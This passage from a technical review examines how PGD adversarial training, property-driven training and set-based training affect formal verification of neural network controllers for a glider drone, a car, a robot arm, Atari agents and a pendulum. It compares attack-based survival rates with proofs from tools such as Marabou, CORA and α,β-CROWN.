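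Rule 3 may be too strict. It requires a command between 0.184 and 0.19 even when the drone is exactly on the line (y\* = 0), for every speed and rotation rate in the data. The PID teacher reacts to more than the current position, so it might break this rule itself.

The result for rule 4 is hard to believe. By its formula, the rule covers more states as y\* grows, so a larger y\* makes it stricter. If the PGD-trained network satisfies it at every distance, the network's command must be 0.187 or less in all fast, downward-rotating states above the line. Rule 1 requires 0.187 or more in all states at least 30 metres above the line, so the command would have to be exactly 0.187 wherever the two rules overlap. Kessler and colleagues also describe rule 4 as behaviour absent from the training data, and in the companion study a larger network with standard training violated a version of it at every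 randomly sampled state. Perhaps the researchers tried only short distances, or an error in the code left the rule with no states to cover.

Even perfect scores would not show that the drone flies well. A network that always outputs 0.187 never steers, yet it satisfies all four rules at every distance and is perfectly robust.

### Training on a rule instead of a ball

The DL2 and Gödel columns come from property-driven training, which adds the desired rule to the training loss. Flinkow and colleagues changed PGD training in two ways to do this.

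They first replaced the ε-ball with a box that has separate lower and upper limits for each input. The projection step now returns inputs to this box. An ε-ball is the special case in which each input's limits are ε below and ε above its recorded value. A box can also allow any speed while keeping the pitch angle within two degrees.

They then replaced the prediction error in the search with the penalty that a differentiable logic assigns for breaking the rule. In DL2, the condition a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), which is zero when the condition holds and grows with the violation. "And" adds two penalties, and "or" multiplies them. (Their overview table has these two the wrong way round: a product is zero as soon as one condition holds.) The requirement in rule 3 that the command lie between 0.184 and 0.19 becomes

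max(0, 0.184 − f(x)) + max(0, f(x) − 0.19)

A command of 0.192 has a penalty of 0.002. PGD searches the box for the input with the largest penalty, and training lowers a weighted sum of that penalty and the ordinary prediction error. Fuzzy logics instead give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In Gödel logic, "and" takes the smaller of two degrees and "or" takes the larger.

A low average penalty does not prove that the rule holds. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* that DL2 guarantees a rule holds only when the loss is exactly zero, which practically never happens in training.

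Flinkow and colleagues trained their larger drone network separately on each of four rules. The table gives the share of test states where the attack found no violation, and the prediction error as a multiple of the standard network's.

| Rule | Standard: survive | DL2: survive | DL2: error | Fuzzy: survive | Fuzzy: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | 34.38% | 98.44% | 1.8× | 98.44% | 1.9× |
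| Close to the line: moderate command | 0% | 95.31% | 2.9× | 82.81% (Gödel) | 3.0× |
| Above the line, rotating down, fast: pitch up | 0% | 95.31% | 3.4× | 92.19% | 3.2× |
| Lipschitz robustness, L = 0.3 | 0% | 71.88% | 5.1× | 93.75% | 6.0× |

The gains are too large to be noise from the choice of test states, although there may have been only 64 states, since every figure is a multiple of 1/64. The loss of accuracy is also large, and largest for Lipschitz robustness. A controller with five or six times the error might follow the line worse, however smooth it is, and the companion study includes no flight tests.

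Some of the lost accuracy may come from the boxes. Whether a drone is "far above the line" depends on both its height and its horizontal position, and a box with fixed limits cannot express that relation, as Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge. They instead set the height limit using the line's height at the recorded state's horizontal position, but by their published definitions the horizontal position can still vary over its whole range. For a state recorded at 20 metres forward, the "far above" box contains every height from −18 metres upwards, so it includes a drone 5 metres forward at a height of −15 metres, which is 10 metres below the line. Training pushes the network to pitch down there too, when it should pitch up.

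These results come from attacks, and proofs could give very different ones. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) attacked image classifiers trained with such logics, then checked the same classifiers with Marabou. They tested whether the correct digit keeps the highest score for ε = 0.2 and averaged the results over five training runs.

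| Training on MNIST | Survive attack | Proved | Undecided after 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fuzzy logics | 92% to 95% | 0% | Under 1% |
| DL2 | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Quantitative linear logic | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

For the fuzzy logics, Marabou settled more than 99% of the queries and found a counterexample each time. The lack of proofs therefore comes from violations that the attack missed, on over nine images in ten, and not from a weak verifier. A likely reason is that the fuzzy penalties go flat once a rule holds, which leaves the search with no direction to follow. DL2 has the same weakness. Quantitative linear logic, which the team designed to avoid it, had the lowest survival rate of the three and by far the most proofs.

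On the drone, networks trained with fuzzy logic also withstood more attacks on the Lipschitz rule than those trained with DL2, so part of their lead may be due to a weaker attack. The attack probably misses fewer violations on the drone than on images, because it searches only six inputs and restarts 80 times. But no verifier has confirmed the survival rates.

The critical distances are another reason for caution. Kessler and colleagues used networks from this line of work, trained for rule 1 with y\* = 2, and Marabou proved the rule only from 27 or 30 metres above the line. If those are the networks that survived 98.44% of attacks, and Marabou found real violations at shorter distances, the attack missed many violations. A violation just under 27 metres above the line lies no lower than about −15 metres, and the published "far above" box includes it for every test state more than 17 metres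 forward. However, the networks may differ, and Kessler and colleagues mention unresolved problems with Marabou.

The mismatch also shows how much stricter a general rule is than a high success rate. A network that passes at 63 of 64 states has a success rate of 98.44%, but its one failure makes the general rule false.

### A proved flight from one range of heights

For the flight test, CORA computed every position the drone could reach from starting heights between 1.43 and 4.29 metres above the line. The other five state variables had exact starting values, including a forward speed of 1 metre per second and a level wing. The drone had to be within 2 metres of the line after 20 seconds. The PGD-trained network passed, but the standard network failed.

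This is the drone study's strongest result for PGD training, and the only one that includes the physics. It also shows that the general rules were stricter than this flight required. The PGD-trained network satisfies rule 1 only from 30 metres, yet it brings the drone within 2 metres, because most of the states the rule covers never occur in this flight.

Kessler and colleagues had to simplify the test considerably to make it run. CORA needs the first and second derivatives of the glider's equations, but the full equations have so many nonlinear terms that the derivatives exceeded MATLAB's limits. The researchers restricted the pitch angle and left the drone's rotation out of the formula for the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. The omitted term is at most 0.005 metres per second within the training ranges, compared with a velocity across the wing of 0.04 to 0.61.

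Even then, the over-estimate in the computed sets tended to grow exponentially after relatively few steps, until the program crashed. To prevent this, the researchers divided the starting heights into smaller intervals, computed each separately, and used time steps of only 0.01 seconds, which meant 2,000 steps per flight. Some runs took more than eight hours. Letting a second state variable vary at the start brought the exponential growth back. By contrast, in the unicycle benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, all four state variables vary at the start, but only within narrow intervals, and the equations are much simpler.

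CORA could not prove that the drone with the standard network reaches the goal, but the drone might still reach it. CORA over-estimates the set of states the drone can reach, and the part of that set outside the goal may come from the over-estimate. Simulating flights from many starting heights could settle the question, but only if one of them missed the goal. CORA's developers start with such random simulations in the yearly competition, according to Sasaki and colleagues, but the drone study reports only the computed sets.

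PGD training may have helped by making the network steer better, by giving it gentler slopes that keep CORA's over-estimate small, or by fitting it more closely to the teacher's commands. Kessler and colleagues caution that differences in fit could explain part of the result. A closer fit would also explain the PGD-trained network's higher success rates in the local tests, so the two results are not independent evidence of robustness.

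The test also gives the network the exact state at every control step, although PGD training is meant to protect it against wrong readings. A direct test would let each reading vary by up to ε throughout the flight and compare how far the two drones could stray. The sets would probably explode sooner, but the current result, obtained without sensor errors, is weak evidence of robustness in flight.

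Flattening a controller helps only as long as it still corrects strongly enough. Suppose a vehicle's distance from the line it should follow grows by 10% per step without steering, and the controller subtracts k times the distance at each step. With k = 0.6, the distance halves at every step. With k = 0.05, the controller is twelve times less sensitive to sensor errors, but the distance still grows by 5% per step and is more than two and a half times as large after 20 steps.

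### Rules that do imply safety

The drone's four rules describe sensible steering, but nobody has proved that a controller obeying them stays near the line. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, show how to supply the missing proof. They prove that any controller obeying a certain rule keeps the system safe, and a verifier such as Marabou proves that the network obeys it. This division keeps the network's weights out of the safety proof and the physics out of the verifier's proof. Unlike CORA, the two proofs together can guarantee safety for unlimited time.

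Their first example is a car in a crosswind. The network reads the car's measured sideways position now (p) and one step earlier (q), and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The rule is

if |p| ≤ 3.25 and |q| ≤ 3.25, then |f(p, q) + 2p − q| < 1.25

The command must stay within 1.25 of q − 2p. Any controller that meets this bound keeps the car on the road forever if the wind shifts by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The proof covers sensor errors, which the drone's flight test left out.

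The rule requires little local robustness, since the command could jump by nearly 2.5 between two almost identical readings and the car would still be safe. A controller that always outputs zero is perfectly robust, but it breaks the rule when both readings are 3.25, because the command should then be close to −3.25.

Local robustness can still help to prove such a rule. If the command is correct by some margin at a recorded point and provably changes by less than that margin within the ball around that point, the rule holds throughout the ball. Covering all the car's readings would take 1,089 balls of radius 0.1, but covering the drone's six input ranges with balls of radius 0.01 would take about 16 billion. Local proofs at a few hundred training points therefore cannot prove that the drone is safe, even if they all succeed.

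Daggitt and colleagues also trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units to choose drug doses. Their rule limits the sum of the current blood concentration and the peak that the new dose would add. Training on this rule produced a network that Marabou could verify, and a second proof of about 1,200 lines shows that the concentration never exceeds the safe limit. Property-driven training can therefore lead to a proof. However, this rule is easy to satisfy, since a device that never gives any drug would satisfy it.

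In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) derive the network's rule from a set of commands already proved safe using control theory. They proved that an aircraft collision-avoidance system stays safe for unlimited time in some scenarios, and mapped the regions with counterexamples in others. Kessler and colleagues consider the glider's equations too complex for current tools of this kind.

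Such proofs also depend on how accurately they model the physics. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the approach to motorway driving and reports a significant gap between the model used in the proof and the simulator supplied with the task. CORA's proof for the glider uses simplified two-dimensional equations and assumes still air, although the drone is meant to drift on the wind.

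## Controlled comparisons of training methods in simulated control tasks

The drone study trained only one network per method, so chance could explain the differences between methods. Wendl and colleagues ran a larger comparison on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs per method, each from a different random seed. They judged each agent (a controller trained by reinforcement learning) by a proved limit on its worst possible performance. Training on whole sets of perturbed inputs improved this limit a great deal, but adversarial training did not. However, the limit depends on both how robust the agent is and how tightly a verifier can bound it. A 2026 experiment with a simulated robot arm suggests that loose bounds can hide real gains from PGD training.

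### A proved limit on the worst case

| Task | What the agent reads | Goal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1D quadrotor | Altitude, vertical speed | Hover at a set altitude, starting up to 4 m away | 3 s |
| Inverted pendulum | Angle, rotation rate | Balance upright | 3 s |
| Navigation | Position, heading, speed | Reach a point without hitting an obstacle | 8 s |
| 2D quadrotor | Position, tilt and their rates of change | Hover at a set point | 3 s |

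The agents learned with DDPG. An extra test on the 1D quadrotor used a related algorithm, TD3, and gave broadly similar results. Each agent had hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLU units, 96 in all, compared with eleven in the drone's controller. The training radius was 0.1 in each state variable's own unit, which is 10 centimetres for altitude and nearly 6 degrees for pendulum angle.

For the test, CORA computed the set of states the machine could reach if each reading was wrong by up to a test radius ε at every control step. The reward at each step is the negative of a weighted distance from the target, and Wendl and colleagues used the reward for the farthest state in the set. If the set is centred 0.5 metres above the target and extends 0.2 metres either way, the reward for that step is −0.7. Adding up these rewards, with later ones discounted, gives a lower bound on the worst-case reward,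 which they call "verified performance", whereas an attack gives only an upper bound.

The published formula can underestimate the size of a set because it uses the width of the weighted sum of the set's coordinates. Suppose the vehicle could be anywhere on the diagonal from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), with the target in the middle. The sum x + y is zero along the whole diagonal, so the formula assigns no penalty, although each end is at distance 2 from the target under the reward's distance measure. The error is negligible for the pendulum and the 1D quadrotor, where the second variable has a weight of only 0.01. If the code follows the formula, the bounds for the other two tasks are not strictly proved for any of the training methods.

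### Training on whole sets of inputs

Set-based reinforcement learning is a form of certified training. It represents a set of inputs by a zonotope, a shape with a centre and a list of directions called generators. A point in the zonotope may move from the centre along each generator, by up to the generator's full length either way. The simpler of the two versions that Wendl and colleagues tested works as follows:

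1. Surround the current state with its ε-ball, written as a zonotope with one generator of length ε per state variable.
2. Pass the zonotope through the actor. A linear layer transforms the centre and generators exactly. For a ReLU unit that can switch within the set, use a straight line instead and add a generator that covers the error.
3. Send the centre of the output set to the machine as the command, and record the reward.
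4. Train the critic in the ordinary way.
5. Update the actor with two gradients. One moves the centre towards commands that the critic rates more highly, and the other shortens the generators to make the output set narrower.

In the second version, the sets pass through the critic as well, and training also penalises the width of the critic's output.

The penalty on width rewards more than robustness. Take the earlier example

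g(x) = ReLU(x + 0.05) − ReLU(x − 0.05)

for x between −0.1 and 0.1. Its output zonotope has a generator of 0.05 that comes from the input and one of 0.01875 for each of the two units that can switch. Compare it with h(x) = ReLU(0.5x + 0.05), whose only unit never switches off inside the ball:

| Controller | Largest true change from the centre | Half-width of the zonotope |
|---|---|---|
| g | 0.05 | 0.0875 |
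| h | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An attack finds the same largest change for both controllers, so adversarial training doesn't favor either. Set-based training favors h because its bound is tighter. The penalty therefore makes a controller both less sensitive and easier to bound. Both effects help with a proof, but only the lower sensitivity makes the machine safer.

The penalty is the logarithm of the set's width, so halving the width lowers the penalty by the same amount however narrow the set already is. Because the logarithm has no lower limit, a controller that always gives the same command would in theory have the lowest possible penalty. The critic's gradient opposes this, and Wendl and colleagues found that a very large weight on the penalty slowed or prevented learning.

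Set-based training takes longer than training with adversarial attacks. On the 1D quadrotor, ten episodes took 2.8 seconds with set-based training, 2.0 with the gradient-based attack, and 1.6 with ordinary training. On the larger Hopper task, ten set-based episodes took 344 seconds, about two and a half times as long as with the maximal action difference (MAD) attack.

### Better under attack, no better in proofs

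Agents trained on random or gradient-based attacks outperformed ordinary agents when Wendl and colleagues tested them against the same kinds of attack. But neither these agents nor the MAD-trained ones had a better proved worst-case reward than ordinary agents. Set-based agents could be verified at radii up to nine times larger, and on the quadrotor they stayed robust beyond the training radius of 0.1. Wendl and colleagues plot the other results as curves and give no table of radii.

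The simpler set-based version had the best proved reward at large radii but could fall behind ordinary training at small ones. Its 1D quadrotor flew more slowly and reached the target later. Also penalising the critic's output recovered some of the lost reward. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) found a similar limit with a different kind of guarantee. Training agents to avoid risk first raised their certified reward, then lowered it as they became too cautious.

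Wendl and colleagues also timed four reachability tools on the navigation task:

| Tool | Ordinary agent | Set-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423.45 s | 1.99 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130.12 s | 20.65 s |
| JuliaReach | No proof | 4.49 s |
| NNV | No proof | 1,903.24 s |

The set-based agent was 213 times faster to verify than the ordinary agent with CORA, but only six times faster with CROWN-Reach. CORA can use zonotopes, the same kind of set used in training, so some of the advantage is probably specific to that representation. Two tools also proved the ordinary agent safe, so it met the same requirement as the set-based agent in this test, although the proof took longer. The timings don't include an adversarially trained agent.

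### How far this counts against PGD training

Only MAD, one of the three attacks, resembles PGD, and Wendl and colleagues don't report how many steps it used. The long training time with MAD on Hopper suggests more than one step.

How the attacks entered training also matters. Wendl and colleagues describe all three attacks as ways of choosing a worst-case reading, so the agents presumably learned by acting on false readings. Zhang and colleagues had already found that this often made training unstable or added little robustness against strong attacks. The comparison includes one smoothing method, RORL, designed mainly for learning from recorded data. RORL also fell short of set-based training, but it differs from Zhang and colleagues' penalty on changes in the command.

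Loose bounds are a bigger concern. Because over-estimates compound over a flight, an agent can become more robust even though the proof still fails at a larger radius. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) trained two controllers to steer a simulated vehicle, one with a weight of 4 on the size of the computed sets and the other with a weight of 0.05. The vehicle moved almost identically under both, and simulated runs covered nearly the same region, but the computed sets were much tighter for the controller trained with the weight of 4.

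It would help to use a complete verifier to check the commands that Wendl and colleagues' agents give around individual states. The agents have only 96 hidden units, so the verifier could probably answer most queries, and the results would not include the error that builds up over a flight.

### A robot arm trained with multi-step PGD

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, made the comparison that is missing above. Their simulated robot arm puts a bowl in a drawer and closes it. A fixed image network condenses two camera views into 32 numbers, and a smaller network turns these into the next ten commands. The researchers started every method from the same trained policy and gave it the same data and training budget, so that only the training signal differed:

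- Behaviour-only training imitates the recorded commands, with no robustness penalty.
- Consistency training penalises differences between the commands for a normal view and for a view from a slightly shifted camera.
- PGD training penalises the largest change in the commands that an attack finds in a box around the 32 numbers. The attack uses 40 steps and four restarts.
- Set-based training penalises the width of the output zonotope for the same box.

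The sensitivity test used 200 starting positions, each with one random camera shift of up to one degree and one millimetre along each axis. For each position, it recorded the largest change in the commands over 16 states. The second-largest of the 200 results is called the "99% radius". For a new starting position and a new random shift, the change stays within this radius with a probability of at least 99%. The radius does not bound the change under the worst possible shift.

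| Training | 99% radius, three seeds | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.231, 0.181, 0.191 | 0.191 |
| Consistency | 0.220, 0.201, 0.186 | 0.201 |
| PGD | 0.173, 0.138, 0.114 | 0.138 |
| Set-based | 0.111, 0.113, 0.077 | 0.111 |

PGD training reduced the radius on every seed, by 24% to 40%. Judged by the medians, this was about two thirds of the reduction from set-based training. A single value so close to the top of 200 could be erratic, but the two methods ranked in the same order at the 90% and 95% levels. The PGD policy from the first seed also failed the researchers' requirement of 85% success at the task, which all three set-based policies met.

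The training methods differed far more in their provable bounds than in the controllers' behaviour. Huang and colleagues divided the zonotope's width by the largest change that a stronger attack found in the same box. The median ratio was 16 for set-based training and over 500 for each of the other methods, including PGD. Their provable bound on the changes caused by the camera shifts was more than a hundred times smaller with set-based training than with any other method. PGD training had made the arm's commands noticeably steadier, but the bounds alone showed almost no benefit from it.

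The same thing may have happened in Wendl and colleagues' comparison, but the arm's network is much wider than theirs and has 32 perturbed inputs instead of two to six, so its bounds are probably looser. The arm results therefore weaken the case against PGD training, but they don't show that Wendl and colleagues' adversarially trained agents were more robust than they appeared.

Set-based training can also reduce sensitivity while lowering task success. Huang and colleagues compared it with training on randomly altered images across ten tasks, with one seed each. The median radius ratio was two in favour of set-based training, but its success rate without camera shifts fell on six tasks, including from 60% to 30% on putting soup and sauce in a basket. Only three of the ten set-based policies met the 85% requirement.

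These results also help explain why the drone study found small gains in its proofs. Its controller had only eleven hidden units and its verifier was complete, so loose bounds could hide much less of the controller's robustness. The flight test also used exact readings and narrow starting intervals, which made tight bounds easier to compute. CORA's proof for the PGD-trained drone therefore does not contradict Wendl and colleagues' result.

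### Certificates for discrete actions

When a controller chooses from a list of actions, a verifier can check whether any permitted input error changes the choice. The action certification rate is the share of actions during a run that provably stay the same. Most of the available figures are a few years old. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, collected these for Atari games, with errors of up to 1/255 of the pixel range:

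| Training | Freeway | RoadRunner | Pong | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (DQN) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Penalty computed from a relaxation (SA-DQN) | 100% | 60.2% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Loss computed from bounds (RADIAL-DQN) | 99.8% | 99.4% | 89.5% | 98.2% |
| Lipschitz-constrained network (SortRL) | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

SA-DQN is the certified version of Zhang and colleagues' penalty. The table has no row for plain adversarial training because Nie and colleagues give no certification rate for it. The closest method they list, RS-DQN, combines adversarial training with provably robust training, but its certification rate was not available.

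SortRL, which Nie and colleagues developed, needs almost no extra computation to produce its certificates. By design, no action's score can change by more than the largest change in any one input. An error of at most ε in each input can therefore lower the best action's score by at most ε and raise another's by at most ε. If the best action leads by 0.04, the network is certain to still choose it under any error smaller than 0.02, or about 5/255. Nie and colleagues trained the network to imitate an ordinary agent while widening the lead of the chosen action.

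An agent with a low certification rate can still withstand attacks. In Pong, an ordinarily trained agent (A3C) kept its perfect score of 21 under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255 and 3/255, although the verifier certified none of its actions at 1/255. A high certification rate at one radius also does not guarantee robustness at a larger one. SA-DQN had a rate of 100% in Pong at 1/255, but its score fell to −19.75 under attack at 5/255, close to the minimum of −21.

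The certification rate also treats all actions alike, although one changed action may be harmless and another may cause a crash. Wu and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with a certified safety radius, the largest ε for which they can prove that no sequence of input errors leads to an unsafe state. For a simulated car on a highway, their method works as follows:

1. Bound the positions of other cars that the perception network could report for any image within ε of the true one.
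2. Find every action that the controller could choose for positions within those bounds.
3. Simulate each of these actions, and repeat the first two steps at every state the car could reach, for 5, 10 or 15 decisions.
4. If no path comes too close to another car, increase ε and try again. Otherwise, return the last ε that passed.

The tree of possible actions grows quickly, but most states allow only a few actions. With 15 decisions, the search visited fewer than one in 100,000 of the tree's states.

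Wu and colleagues tested plain PGD training in three driving scenarios. It gave no meaningful certified radius, and neither did training without attacks. PGD training also often reduced the reward. Methods that trained on interval bounds did better, though unevenly. The most consistent was a hybrid that combined RADIAL's loss with a bound on the errors in the predicted positions. Wu and colleagues reported these results in charts, without exact figures.

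This is a more direct test of PGD than Wendl and colleagues' comparison, but loose bounds affect it too. The method puts a box around the predicted positions and then bounds the controller's output over that box, so the errors of both steps add up. The perception network also takes images as input, and even strong verifiers can prove almost nothing about PGD-trained image classifiers of moderate size. A certified radius near zero therefore does not show whether the PGD-trained driver was unsafe or only impossible to certify with this method.

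### Controllers trained directly on bounds

In other recent work, Chaudhury and colleagues train controllers using bounds on the whole control loop, without recorded commands or rewards. At each training step, they compute a box of reachable states for every time step of the run, and the loss penalises boxes that are far from the goal, overlap an obstacle or are large. A controller trained this way provably steered a simulated vehicle past two obstacles to its goal in 24 time steps. The method also worked for a quadrotor model with six state variables.

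The loss also includes a term that makes successive boxes similar. In one run, the box at step 23 lay entirely inside the box at step 22, so a finite calculation was enough to prove that the vehicle can never leave the earlier box once it is inside. The guarantee is loose, because the box was about 5.5 units long and the goal region only 1.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* describes a related algorithm for networks that predict a machine's motion. Its loss combines the prediction error over several steps with a penalty computed from the reachable sets. With some adaptation, the algorithm can also train controllers.

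*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains a controller together with a measure of distance between states, and uses linear bounds to compute the training loss over a whole region. A loss of zero or less proves that the system is contracting there, meaning that trajectories that stay in the region move closer together at a guaranteed rate. Neither this method nor that of Chaudhury and colleagues needs an attack to find a bad state, because the bounds cover every state in the region.

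## PGD as a search for counterexamples when training stability certificates

Researchers also use PGD to search a machine's possible states for ones that violate a stability condition. They train the controller together with a second function, the certificate, until the search finds no more violations, and then use a verifier to prove that none remain. The result is a region of states from which the machine provably behaves well, so researchers usually report the volume of that region rather than a success rate over tested points.

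*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) certified a region for a simulated pendulum that was 78 times larger than an older method could certify. Most of the increase came from a better verifier, and training contributed a factor of about 1.5.

### The Lyapunov condition

A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number that behaves like energy. Write x\* for the target state, such as a pendulum standing upright. In the form that Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use, V must satisfy three conditions throughout a region S:

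- V(x\*) = 0
- V(x) > 0 at every other state
- V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x), for some fixed κ between 0 and 1

The energy V falls at every step, so the machine must settle at the target. The region S contains the states in a chosen box where V is below some level ρ. If the next state also stays in the box, the machine can never leave S, because leaving would require V to rise. S is therefore a proven part of the region of attraction, which is the set of all starting states from which the machine eventually reaches the target.

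The verifier has to check only one control step for every state in S, and the guarantee then holds at all future times. This avoids the over-estimate in CORA's reachability analysis, which grows over time.

In the earlier vehicle example, the distance x from the line grows by 10% per step without steering. If the controller subtracts 0.6x, the distance halves at each step and V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value. If the steering can subtract at most 0.3 per step, the controller reaches its limit at x = 0.5. Beyond that point, the next distance is 1.1x − 0.3, which is smaller than x only if x is below 3. The region of attraction therefore runs from −3 to 3. With κ = 0.01, V = x² is a valid certificate for the part from −2.86 to 2.86.

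### Adding disturbances

The Lyapunov condition assumes that nothing pushes the machine off course. Dissipativity extends it to a disturbance d, such as wind. Write e for the deviation that the engineer wants to keep small. Junnarkar and colleagues require two things for every disturbance up to a given size:

- A machine that starts in the region never leaves it.
- V(next state) − V(x) ≤ s(d, e)

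V is now called a storage function, and s is the supply rate. The machine can store no more energy than the disturbance supplies. A common choice is s = γ²|d|² − |e|², where |d| and |e| are the ordinary lengths of the two vectors. Adding up the inequality over a whole run, and using the fact that V is never negative, gives

sum of |e|² ≤ V(starting state) + γ² · sum of |d|²

so γ limits how strongly the machine can amplify a disturbance.

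In the vehicle example, with a push of up to 0.1 per step, the region that the vehicle provably never leaves shrinks to the range from −2 to 2. Close to the line, where the steering is below its limit, the next distance is 0.5x + d. With V = 2x² and γ = 2, the right side of the inequality exceeds the left by 0.5(x − 2d)², which is never negative, so the condition holds. No smaller γ would work, because a steady push d holds the vehicle at x = 2d.

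Junnarkar and colleagues also allow the model of the machine to be wrong within set limits. They then require the conditions to hold for every machine within those limits, and call this robust dissipativity.

### Why random samples miss violations

Junnarkar and colleagues combine the requirements into one number φ, which is positive wherever all of them hold. Training has to make φ positive throughout the region, but violations can be confined to a tiny part of it.

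In their pendulum test, φ depends on five numbers: the angle, the rotation rate, two memory values inside the controller, and the disturbance. If the violations span a tenth of each number's range, they fill 1/100,000 of the search box, and 10,000 random samples have about a 90% chance of missing them all. PGD starts from random points and follows the gradient of φ downwards, so it can reach a small region of violations from a much larger area around it. The gradient passes through the controller, the storage function and the pendulum's equations, so PGD needs a known model of the pendulum.

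Random sampling can also put too few training points inside the region of attraction. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart, and the region of attraction they found filled less than 1% of the training box. Nearly all random samples would have landed outside it, where the controller could not bring the pole back. The researchers therefore also used PGD to pick a balanced mix of training points inside and outside the current estimate of the region.

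### The training loop

Junnarkar and colleagues begin with a working controller and a quadratic storage function, xᵀPx. Both come from linear matrix inequalities (LMIs), a classical technique that replaces each nonlinear part of the system with quadratic limits. They then multiply the storage function by a factor that a neural network computes. For the first pendulum experiment, this factor always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so V stays positive whatever the network learns. Training proceeds as follows:

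1. Draw random states and disturbances from the current box.
2. Run PGD from random starting points to find where φ is lowest, and store the worst points in a ranked buffer.
3. Use PGD again to estimate the lowest value of V on the surface of the box. This value becomes ρ, so that the region fits inside the box.
4. Update the controller and the storage function to reduce the violations at the random points and at points from the buffer. A further term rewards a larger region.
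5. When PGD has found no violation for a set number of rounds, simulate runs from a larger box. Enlarge the current box to contain the runs that reach the target.
6. Stop when the box no longer grows.

The reward for size in step 4 is essential. Without it, training could remove every violation by shrinking the region to almost nothing.

After training, the researchers freeze both networks and use bisection to search for the largest ρ that α,β-CROWN can prove. If the proof succeeds at one level, they try a higher one, and if it fails, they try a lower one. They test each level with PGD first, and if they find a counterexample, they rule out that level without running the verifier.

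The verifier checks a box around each candidate region. The researchers find this box by sampling and adding a small margin, but they describe no separate proof that it contains the whole region, so this step falls slightly short of a full proof. The margin is probably sufficient with four state variables, but a verifier could check it.

### Where the 78-fold gain came from

The pendulum is half a metre long, and its motor is barely strong enough to hold it horizontal. In the first experiment, a disturbance of up to a tenth of the motor's limit acts on the pendulum, and the proof must establish γ = 100. In the second, there is no disturbance, but the motor's torque may differ from the commanded value by up to 25%, and V must never increase. The areas below are measured over the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, in radians times radians per second.

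| | Disturbance: area | Relative to LMI | Uncertain motor: area | Relative to LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI proof, before training | 0.16 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN, before training | 8.2 | 51.2 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| α,β-CROWN, storage function trained | 10.8 | 67.5 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| α,β-CROWN, both trained | 12.5 | 78.1 | 8.1 | 10.2 |

The first two rows describe the same controller and storage function, so they differ only in the method of proof. In the first experiment, changing that method enlarged the region 51-fold, because α,β-CROWN analyses the sine in the pendulum's equation and the motor's limit directly, while the LMI method replaces them with loose quadratic bounds. Training both networks then multiplied the area by 1.52. In the second experiment, changing the method multiplied the area by 7.6, and training by 1.35.

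The 51-fold factor may also overstate the new verifier's advantage. The LMI proof had to use a storage function that the researchers had designed without accounting for the limits on the motor and the disturbance. A storage function designed with those limits in mind might have given the LMI method a larger region.

Most of the gain came from training the storage function, which does not change how the pendulum moves. With the controller fixed, this training multiplied the area covered by the proof by 1.32 in the first experiment and 1.17 in the second. Training the controller as well multiplied it by a further 1.16 and 1.14. This further gain may not all come from a better controller, because training both networks used a more ambitious growth target than training the storage function alone.

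Every run includes PGD, and training also used random samples, the reward for size and the expanding box, so PGD's share of the 1.52 is unknown. Its contribution could be small. It could also be essential, because without PGD, violations might remain after training, and the verifier could then prove only a smaller region, perhaps smaller than before training. Junnarkar and colleagues could test this by setting the weight of the PGD term to zero. They also give only one result per setting, so it isn't clear how much the areas vary between training runs.

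A γ of 100 gives a very loose bound. At the largest disturbance, 0.075 newton metres, it allows a typical deviation of 7.5, with the angle in radians and the rotation rate in radians per second. An angle of 7.5 radians is more than a full turn. Against strong disturbances, the guarantee that the pendulum never leaves the region is probably more useful than the γ bound.

### How close the attack and the proof came

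For the two trained networks in the first experiment, PGD found no violation in a region of area 13.1, and α,β-CROWN verified a region of area 12.5. The largest region that this storage function can certify has an area between these two values, so the verified region covers at least 95% of it. Before training, both areas were 8.2.

The gap is far smaller than for Xiao and colleagues' PGD-trained digit classifier, for which the verifier left most images undecided. The pendulum problem has only five inputs, so α,β-CROWN can split the input box until the bounds are tight.

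Still, training made the proof somewhat harder. Junnarkar and colleagues attribute the new gap to relaxation error in the trained storage function, which contains a network with two layers of 128 units. PGD may also have missed some violations. Verification time rose from 9 to 26 minutes in the first experiment and from 21 to 96 minutes in the second, while training took 6 and 19 minutes, respectively.

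### From exact solvers to cheap counterexamples

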